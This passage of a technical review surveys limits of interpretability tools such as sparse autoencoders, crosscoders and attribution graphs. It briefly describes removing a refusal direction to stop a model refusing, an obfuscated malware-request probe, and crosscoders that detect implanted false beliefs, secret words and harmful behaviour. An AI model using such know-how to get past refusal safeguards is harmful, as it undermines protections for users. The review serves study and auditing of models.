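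Huang and colleagues partly repaired the problem by adding a term to the training loss that pushes features active on a text to stay above competing features on a paraphrase. On texts not used to design the repair, sensitivity for rarer features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The repair helped slightly on Qwen2.5 1.5B (0.929 to 0.946) and not at all on Gemma 2 9B (0.647 to 0.639). Rarer features in the repaired GPT-2 dictionary still dropped out on about 45% of paraphrases. Not all of these are errors, because a feature for a particular word should turn off when a paraphrase removes that word.

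### The text a dictionary learns from

The $p$ in the derivation is a concept's frequency in the text used to train the dictionary. A concept can be important to the model and come up often when the model is used, yet be rare in that text. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this with refusal, which is common in a chat model's responses but rare in general collections of text.

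Kissane and colleagues used a known target, the refusal direction. This is the model's average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus its average activation at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse much less. Kissane and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on activations from Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using 400 million tokens for each dictionary. One used text from the Pile, a large collection that includes web pages, academic papers, books and code, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

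The dictionaries did equally well on the usual scores, each explaining about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text. But the Pile dictionary needed more than 32 features to reproduce the refusal direction better than one feature from the chat dictionary did. The two features in the chat dictionary that rose most on harmful instructions were clearly about harmful requests, while the corresponding features in the Pile dictionary responded to the ends of the assistant's answers and to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile dictionary's closest single feature seemed to be about harm in general and was active on words like "bomb".

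Removing the direction of the best chat feature was slightly more effective at stopping the model from refusing than removing the refusal direction itself. A researcher with only the Pile dictionary could have reported that the model had no clean refusal feature, but that result would have reflected the dictionary's training data rather than the model.

The training text mattered more than the model. A dictionary trained on chat text with activations from the base model, which has had no training as a chatbot, reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with the chat model's own activations. Researchers can reduce this kind of miss fairly easily by adding relevant text, but this is harder if they don't know what they are looking for or if nobody has examples of the behaviour. The result also means that a general-purpose dictionary is weak evidence about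 specialised concepts. Kissane and colleagues tested one small model with one dictionary per dataset and the older SAE design, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several refusal directions that point different ways but have much the same effect when researchers add them to the activations. They differ mainly in how the model refuses, for example by citing a policy or by asking for clarification. A dictionary that fails to reproduce one refusal direction could therefore still have a good feature for another.

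### Concepts that lie along curves

A dictionary can also miss a concept by breaking it into pieces. Some concepts, such as temperature, colour, years and days of the week, vary continuously or in a cycle, and a model may arrange their values along a curve. Researchers call such a curve, or a curved surface, a manifold. If the days of the week lie on a circle, no single direction corresponds to "day of the week".

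The sparsity penalty favors covering a curve with many local features. Suppose the points lie on a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary has four features, pointing north, east, south and west. It can reproduce any point, but a point to the north-east needs two features, each at strength 0.71. With $\lambda = 0.2$, this leaves a loss of about 0.26. A fifth feature pointing directly north-east would reduce the loss to 0.19. Adding a feature in any gap between two others can lower the loss in the same way.

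In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They first showed that the curves affect the model's behaviour. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's predictions changed smoothly. They then trained five types of dictionary, including JumpReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and analysed only the dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance.

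The dictionaries spread each curve over many features that responded to overlapping parts of it. Ideally, a curve that lies in a plane would need only a few features, all of which would help to reproduce every point on it. When the concept was the year, most dictionaries had some features that followed the last digit, and so were active every tenth year, and others that followed the decade. A person searching for a "year" feature would find pieces of the concept but might not recognise them. The dictionaries kept most of the information, so the search for single features failed more than the reconstruction did.

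None of the five types avoided the problem, so better training has not yet solved it, though better searching helps somewhat. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another, after allowing for how common each was. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions worked much less well, because features for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. They still regard grouping by activity as a workaround, since many features respond to a mixture of things.

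Curved concepts could also make it harder for a dictionary to find rare ones. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the circle could use up dozens of features before the loss stopped falling. If a common concept behaves like this, a larger dictionary may spend its extra features on that concept. They assumed that concept frequencies fall with rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each curved concept falls with the number of features $n$ as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that a dictionary with $N$ features discovers grows only as

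$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many features would find only 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single curved concept, a dictionary with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. Nobody knows whether real dictionaries waste features on this scale. When Michaud and colleagues also varied the points' distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, the loss levelled off after only a few features.

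### The error that does not go away

If every miss came from rarity, a large enough dictionary would eventually reproduce the activations almost perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by comparing dictionaries of different sizes for Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active features per token. The share of variance that a dictionary with $W$ features fails to explain fitted the curve

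$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

This gives an error of about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. A billion features would leave about 19%, and no number of features would bring it below 18.6%. The largest dictionaries had about a million features, so any figure beyond that is an extrapolation. The 18.6% limit also applies only at this level of sparsity, and allowing more active features lowers the error.

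Engels and colleagues tried to find out what the error consists of. A linear map from the original activation could predict part of it, as one would expect if that part contained directions the dictionary hadn't learned yet. The rest, around 12% of the variance, stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. A new SAE trained on this remainder reconstructed it poorly and had less interpretable features. Yet leaving the remainder out harmed the model's predictions about as much as one would expect from its size.

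The remainder is therefore unlikely to consist only of rare concepts that a larger dictionary would capture. Weak concepts below the sparsity threshold would also leave an error that no increase in size removes, and they could account for some of the error that a linear map can predict. Because the floor of 18.6% measures variance rather than the number of concepts, it might correspond to thousands of missed concepts or very few.

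Choosing the features' strengths by a slower search instead of with the encoder reduced the constant part of the error only slightly. Predicting some of the error from the output of dictionaries in earlier layers reduced it more.

### Dictionaries that disagree

A researcher who finds nothing in one dictionary can try another of a different size. The two often contain different features, and not only because the larger one has more. Leask and colleagues trained a small dictionary on the feature directions of a larger one to test whether the larger dictionary's features were combinations of other features. A feature for Einstein broke down into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Some features in larger dictionaries were thus mixtures of simpler features that a smaller dictionary represented separately.

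A larger dictionary is therefore not simply a smaller one with additions, and a concept that is easy to find at one size may be hard to find at another. Leask and colleagues doubt that any size gives a single correct list of features, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

Even two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same text, can learn different features if they start from different random numbers. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this happens because there are many equally good ways to cover a curve with local features, just as there are many ways to cut a circle into arcs. One dictionary might learn a feature for the 1990s, and another might learn features for 1985–1995 and 1995–2005. A search for "the 1990s" would succeed in the first and perhaps fail in the second, although both reproduce the activations equally well.

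These disagreements make a second search worthwhile, but two searches are rarely independent. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a large dictionary's error on each token well by multiplying a small dictionary's error by a constant. The larger dictionary made smaller errors, but mostly on the same tokens. Two dictionaries therefore probably miss the same concept more often than they would if their misses were independent. Given the refusal result, a dictionary trained on different text looks like a better choice for the second search than one that differs only in size.

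### Features that seem to be missing from one of two models

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a base model often already has a concept that chat training appears to have added. The concept appears new because a crosscoder for the base model and its chat version gives the corresponding feature a decoder vector near zero for the base model.

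Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the standard loss, which penalises a feature's strength times the combined length of its two vectors, creates false absences. The first is the threshold from the rarity derivation. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The base model's share of the feature is at the threshold of $\lambda/2$, so the loss is lowest when the base model's vector is zero. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error. They call this complete shrinkage.

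The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for the two models. A single shared feature of strength $f$ costs

$$\lambda f\left(\|d^{\text{chat}}\| + \|d^{\text{base}}\|\right)$$

and two separate features, each with a vector for only one model, cost $\lambda f\|d^{\text{chat}}\| + \lambda f\|d^{\text{base}}\|$, which is the same. The penalty therefore gives training no reason to keep the concept together. A researcher would see one concept unique to the chat model and another unique to the base model, when in fact both models have the same one.

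To measure these errors in Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues took each feature that appeared to exist only in the chat model and found the amount of it that best explained the base model's activations. They then divided this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated one ratio for the reconstruction error, to detect shrinkage, and another for the reconstruction, to detect decoupling.

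The standard crosscoder had 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat model. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of features that were clearly shared by both models, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5. Most of these apparent differences between the models came from the training loss.

Minder and colleagues largely fixed this by changing the loss. They trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize the length of the vectors and keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of texts. Nearly all of its chat-specific features passed the test, and it found more genuine ones than the standard crosscoder. They included features for false information, personal questions to the chatbot and several kinds of refusal. Studies that used the older loss to report that a base model lacked a concept are worth rechecking.

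BatchTopK doesn't solve the opposite problem, where a crosscoder misses a real difference between the models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that this happens when further training changes a model only slightly, for example by teaching it one false fact. Such a change affects few tokens, so capturing it barely improves the reconstruction, and features common to both models take nearly all of the limited active places.

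To make the difference matter more, they add a term to the loss for how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the two models' activations, and allow only features outside a reserved shared group to contribute to that prediction. They also include texts in which each model answers the same kinds of prompts, since the answers reflect what the extra training changed. In ten models with known changes, including false beliefs, a secret word and broadly harmful behaviour, they found features that brought out or suppressed the new behaviour when used for steering. Earlier crosscoders had not produced features with comparable effects. The variance explained by the new crosscoder was usually within one or two percentage points of that explained by the standard ones, so the usual scores would not have shown which crosscoders had missed the change.

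## Prompts on which attribution graphs miss the deciding step

An attribution graph can leave out a step even when the dictionary behind it has a good feature for the concept. Ameisen and colleagues published several prompts on which this happened. On each one, the graph omitted the part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation that most needed explaining. They traced each failure to a choice in the method's design, and researchers have since partly corrected one of these choices.

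### Where a head reads from, but not why

One prompt opens with a sentence about how much the narrator loved visiting Aunt Sally, and breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" at the first mention of the name have edges directly to the output and to other features that promote "Sally" as the output. So the model outputs "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but the graph doesn't show why it copied the name rather than "visiting" or "sad", which also appeared earlier.

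The model probably used an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Researchers had already explained this mechanism in two-layer models without MLPs, so on this prompt the new method explained less than older ones did. Attribution graphs miss the mechanism because they freeze attention patterns, which lets them show what information a head carried but not why it read from that position.

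A reader can guess the missing step in the Sally example, but this is harder with a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it correctly chose B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", and to the letter itself. It did not show how the model picked 1945.

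Further manual investigation found three features that are active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that they were crucial to the response. The dictionary had therefore learned features for the deciding step, but they seemed to act by changing where attention heads read from, and the graph has no edges to represent that effect.

Ameisen and colleagues chose their published case studies partly because attention was not central to them. They found that on many other prompts, treating attention as constant made the graphs essentially useless. Newer tools often do the same, including *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. *DifFRACT* also covers only some of the model's layers, so its graphs don't show a feature's effects if they appear only in later layers.

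### A request the dictionary could not read

Another prompt was a request for an office macro that searches for passwords, with the letters of several words scrambled or oddly capitalised, such as "EtEIaFTxLRS", an anagram of "exfiltrates". The model refused. The graph showed refusal features at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Since error nodes have no incoming edges and no interpretation, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what caused the refusal.

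The model may have unscrambled the words and recognised a request for malware, or it may have reacted only to "passwords" or to the strange spelling. The graph doesn't show which of these happened, and which one it was affects how the model would treat the next disguised request.

Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised by the result, because the prompt looks so unlike the text the dictionary was trained on. This is a problem for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that matter. It also makes a dictionary's average reconstruction error a poor guide to its error on a particular prompt. The share of error nodes on the relevant words is more useful, and anyone reading the graph can check it.

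### Features that matter because they are inactive

Graphs contain only active features, which keeps them to a manageable size. But a model's response can depend on a feature being switched off.

Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model apologised and said it had no record of him. In the graph, the apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which received input from features that are active whenever the model is acting as an assistant. Declining to answer therefore seems to be the default. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model said "Basketball".

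An ordinary graph of the Jordan answer leaves out this suppression. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1. It receives 1.5 from the assistant features and −1.2 from the "known answer" features. The total, 0.3, is below the threshold, so the feature's activation and outgoing edges are all zero, and it drops out of the graph. Without the −1.2, it would have been active at 1.5 and pushed the model towards an apology.

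The same mechanism explains why the model hallucinated when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Activating the same features on the Batkin question made it name a seemingly random sport.

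These interventions support the explanation, but it is incomplete. Most had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

Lindsey and colleagues knew which inactive features to add to the graph because they had compared two prompts that differed only in whether the person was famous. This comparison works when a researcher can guess which difference between prompts matters. If a model misled a customer because something had suppressed a "mention the risks" feature, a researcher who didn't think to look for that feature would see nothing unusual in the graph. Adding every inactive feature is impractical, since a large dictionary has tens of millions of them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that become active when another single feature is removed.

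Studying the fixed weights between features, without any particular prompt, does not necessarily avoid the problem. Millions of features have accidental connections that never affect the model, and a natural way to filter these out is to keep only pairs of features that are sometimes active together. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the filter discards a connection that matters.

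### Twelve prompts with no feature in common

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", then looked for a feature that was active on all of them and found none. Each feature that promoted the word was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each represents a different kind of context in which "during" comes next.

This feature splitting, which also occurs in sparse autoencoders, makes graphs hard to compare. Someone looking for the same node in every graph would conclude that these twelve completions had nothing in common. Features were less general in larger cross-layer transcoders. A smaller one might have a single "during" feature, but it would also leave more of the computation in error nodes. Grouping the features by hand helps only if researchers recognise that they belong together.

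### What pruning removes

Splitting also makes pruning riskier, because pruning ranks nodes individually by their influence on the output and can remove every piece of a concept whose total influence is substantial. In the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the default setting removed 181 nodes that the loosest setting kept. Together they account for about 15% of the influence, or less than 0.1% each on average. A concept divided among 40 of them could have more influence than some of the nodes the default kept.

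The ranking also applies to only one output token, so a feature that barely affects the next word but matters a sentence later can be left out of that word's graph.

Published diagrams leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues often omit features with an obvious role, such as those marking that a prompt is about mathematics, even though the model needs them. For this reason, they don't measure how much of the computation these simplified diagrams explain. The unpruned graph is therefore a better place to start looking for a missing concept.

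### Explaining attention with pairs of features

In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the problem of frozen attention. To decide where to read from, a head computes a score for each available position. The score depends on the residual stream at two places: the query position, where the head will write its result, and the key position, where it might read. Leaving aside scaling and any adjustment for word order, the score is

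$$s = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the two streams and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of fixed weights belonging to the head. A sparse autoencoder can write each stream as a sum of features, with strengths $a_i$ and directions $u_i$ at the query position, and strengths $b_j$ and directions $v_j$ at the key position. Multiplying out gives

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms for constant vectors and errors}$$

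Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features to the score. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions.

On the World War II question, the important heads had large contributions from the "correct answer" features on the key side. Some of this came from pairing with features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, and some from pairing with the constant vector on the query side. Made-up strengths and weights show how this could select an option:

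| Query side | Key side, at "1945" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| about to answer a multiple-choice question (2) | correct answer (1.5) | 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 |
| constant vector | correct answer (1.5) | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 |

The score for 1945 is 3. If the other two options score 0 and the head attends only to these three options, it puts $e^3/(e^3+2)$, or about 91%, of its attention on 1945. It can then copy that option's letter.

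Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to one of the wrong options, which changed the model's answer. They still could not explain the earlier step, in which the model marked 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question itself seemed to contribute, but error nodes hid what other tokens contributed.

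A model has many heads, so researchers also need to know which ones to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculated how much each head contributed to each edge. This is hard when two features are several layers apart, because information can pass through a different head, or none, at every layer. With 20 heads per layer, five layers allow $21^5$ combinations, or about 4 million. To avoid this, they used sparse autoencoders at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that edges passing through an MLP, which are linear with transcoders, become nonlinear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

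With these tools, Kamath and colleagues explained the Sally example in two steps. One group of heads carries information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

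They also asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, which it answers "Yes", and whether it is red, which it answers "No". They expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare that with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads respond when the stated colour fits the banana and others when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads' scores changed "Yes" to "No". Here the absence of a "work out the colour" step is more convincing because they found another mechanism that could produce the answer, though the model could still be working out the colour in parallel.

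QK attributions explain a head's score at one position, but the head's attention also depends on the scores at the other positions. In the made-up example, giving 1865 a score of 3 as well would cut the attention on 1945 from 91% to 49% without changing any contribution in the table. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores for the other positions, but they have no automatic way to find which competing scores mattered.

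Other groups have changed the attention layers themselves. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that made a model use far fewer attention connections. In ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution through attention. Its graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

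*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed Lorsa, the sparse attention units that the OpenMOSS graphs use. For each unit, Neuronpedia lists the feature pairs that contributed most to where the unit reads from.

### Heads that do more than one prompt suggests

An explanation of what an attention head does on one prompt may not hold on others. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for examining a head's behavior across a large sample of text. They found that this behavior rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

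Earlier work had found that one attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps calculate the width of a line of text. The head also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776". It attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, an unexpected limit that neither its attention patterns nor its QK attributions had revealed.

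Luger and colleagues also studied a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. The head seems to copy, more generally, whatever the model has marked as relevant, including sentiment labels and speakers in a dialogue. The researchers think this is a single behaviour but are not fully convinced, partly because they don't have a description precise enough to test.

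A third head mostly attends between places and people. To find out what it does, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. But this rule did not fit all the ordinary texts on which the head was active, some of which were not about places.

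In one of those texts, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated word, "a". QK attributions showed that a feature for Zambia was active on "a". An earlier head had put it there based on the name of a Zambian charity. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone who looked only at the two connected words would not have seen that a second country was involved.

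Lin and Chanin (June 2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia had made HeadVis available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Researchers can use it to check whether a head's role on one prompt extends to other text. HeadVis doesn't solve the problem of competition, since Luger and colleagues examined one pair of positions at a time.

### What an absent node supports

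Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their methods would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. Their methods succeeded on about a quarter of prompts, and a rough calculation from that rate also gives a small update. If a graph misses an important step 75% of the time and never shows a false one, failing to find the step lowers the probability that it is present from 50% to about 43%. The quarter is not a measured detection rate, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

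In one of their medical examples, Lindsey and colleagues described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It chose chest pain, which would help to distinguish heart failure from a blocked blood supply to the heart. The graph had features for both conditions, but they could not tell from it whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was in each. The model may still have made this comparison, since they could say only that they had identified no such step among the active features in the pruned graph for the word "chest", on this prompt, using a dictionary of 30 million features and with attention frozen.

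## Tests on models and data whose contents are known in advance

Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether their graph had missed a comparison between two illnesses or the model had never made one, because nobody has a full account of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations to check the graph against. Researchers therefore also test their tools on data and models whose contents they already know. They generate artificial activations from a list of features, or set a small network's weights by hand so that it runs a chosen algorithm.

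Researchers give the tool the activations but not the key, then compare its output with the key. Suppose the key lists 100 features and a dictionary returns 80, of which 60 match features in the key. The dictionary's recall is 60%, because it missed 40 of the 100 features, and the other 20 features it returned are false alarms. Two features usually count as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions (the dot product after scaling each to length 1) is above a cutoff such as 0.8.

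### How many planted features a dictionary finds

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with strengths close to 1. They gave each dictionary exactly 3,200 features and set it to use about 20 at a time, a closer match to the data than anyone could arrange for a real model. They then counted how many of the original directions each type of dictionary recovered.

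| Dictionary | All features equally common | Some features much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The usual score, the share of variance explained, barely reflected this. The three weaker designs explained about 67% of the variance when all features were equally common, and all four designs explained about 71% when their frequencies varied. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, by comparison, explained at least 65%.

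When feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million activations to 6 in a hundred, the dictionaries recovered almost only the most common features. The most common 8% of features made up about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% made up about 99%. A dictionary can therefore account for most occurrences and still miss most of the features.

Rarity can't explain the result in the other column, where BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. Those dictionaries reconstructed the data from the wrong directions. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with it, so subtracting that direction removes about 11% of the squared length. After 20 such steps, about 10% is left, so 20 random directions chosen this way can explain about 90% of the variance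 even if none of them is a true feature.

An ordinary encoder picks its features in one pass, so it can't search this carefully. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick features one at a time, but *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that they improved their reconstructions by exploiting accidental overlaps, without learning the planted features.

### Are planted features too simple?

Korznikov and colleagues activated each planted feature independently. Real concepts form related groups and occur together, and some lie along curves. SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, adds some of this structure. Many of its features form trees, so a feature for "golden retriever" could be active only when the one for "dog" is, but every feature is still a single direction, so the benchmark doesn't include curves.

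Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the simplicity of their benchmark by calling it a lower-bound test. They argue that a dictionary that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to work in a language model, where some concepts may not be directions. They add that dictionaries behave on the benchmark much as they do on real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have the best features despite poor reconstructions. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic data would only have made their task harder.

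This is a good answer to the hope that natural features are easier to find, but it assumes that the artificial task is easier in every respect. The 100-dimensional data may have made recovery unusually hard because its features are more crowded. A typical feature there has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the overlap in SynthSAEBench is similar to that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The way real features overlap may also matter. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out that two overlapping features interfere only when they are active together, and a trained model could keep features that are active together further apart than chance would.

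The ranking of designs also changes from test to test. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench too, and Matryoshka recovered features worst, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best of the designs they compared. The two groups trained their dictionaries with different settings and measured recovery differently. TopK's large advantage on artificial data also disappeared on a real model's activations. The 7–9% figure is therefore not an estimate of recall for any language model. The finding that a dictionary can explain about 70% of the variance while missing nearly all the features does carry over, so explained variance can't be used to measure recall.

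### Dictionaries with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained dictionaries with ones whose training was restricted. In one kind, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the encoder was random and fixed, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In a third, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

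They scored all of these on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept, such as a text's language; guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features can change one of the model's answers without changing related ones, for example changing the country Paris is in to Japan but not the language spoken there. The figures below are for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active features.

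| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one with directions kept near random. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped dictionaries match trained ones. But their main comparisons use whichever handicapped dictionary did best on each measure, and no single one matched the trained dictionary on every measure. Across two models, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

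The dictionary that came closest was also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept it has learned. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a learned concept, the probing score fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. The dictionaries with completely fixed parts are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Their probing scores are more troubling. With over 70,000 features to choose from, one will often separate two kinds of text reasonably well by luck.

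A score is easier to trust if researchers also know what a perfect dictionary would get. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets up this check on SynthSAEBench with an oracle dictionary, whose features are copied from the known true features, and dictionaries with random weights or shuffled directions. If a measure doesn't score the oracle well above the others, it can't be used to determine how many concepts a dictionary has missed.

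### Random networks and the dead salmon

Researchers can also randomise the model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Although the random copies had learned nothing, descriptions of their features scored about as well as descriptions of the trained models' features in many settings, especially for the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

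Some of the features that dictionaries find in random networks are correct. A random network still receives a different vector for each word and passes much of that information on, so a dictionary can find a feature for a particular word. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found learned concepts in a trained model, not that SAEs fail to find them.

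Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that interpretability scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Chess models allow another test, because researchers can work out the position from the moves and check features against it. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because words are already sparse and meaningful before the network processes them. A list of chess moves doesn't explicitly contain concepts such as a knight fork, so the network has to compute them.

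Finding plausible structure where there is none is an old problem in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests. A dictionary search carries the same risk. If someone tests 16,000 features for a link with deception at the 5% level, about 800 will pass by chance even if none is linked to it.

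Méloux and colleagues take their title from the salmon and propose the comparison with randomised copies of the network as a remedy. If $T$ is the score on the real network and $T_b$ the score on copy $b$ out of $B$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies score at least as well as the real network, for example, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The test compared probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 100 random copies of it. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variance from the starting vectors alone. The trained layers raised this figure slightly and random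 layers lowered it, and the difference was clear by the last layers.

The film review result doesn't mean that BERT has no representation of sentiment. A probe on a random copy can succeed by learning which words appear in positive and negative reviews, so the test detects BERT's own representation only if it makes the probe perform noticeably better than that. The test lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate because it requires stronger evidence, and it can't show that a search has missed nothing.

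### A known step that the transcoder skips

Planted features test what a dictionary represents. To test whether a transcoder follows the right steps, researchers need a network whose algorithm they know. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a network with hand-set weights that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

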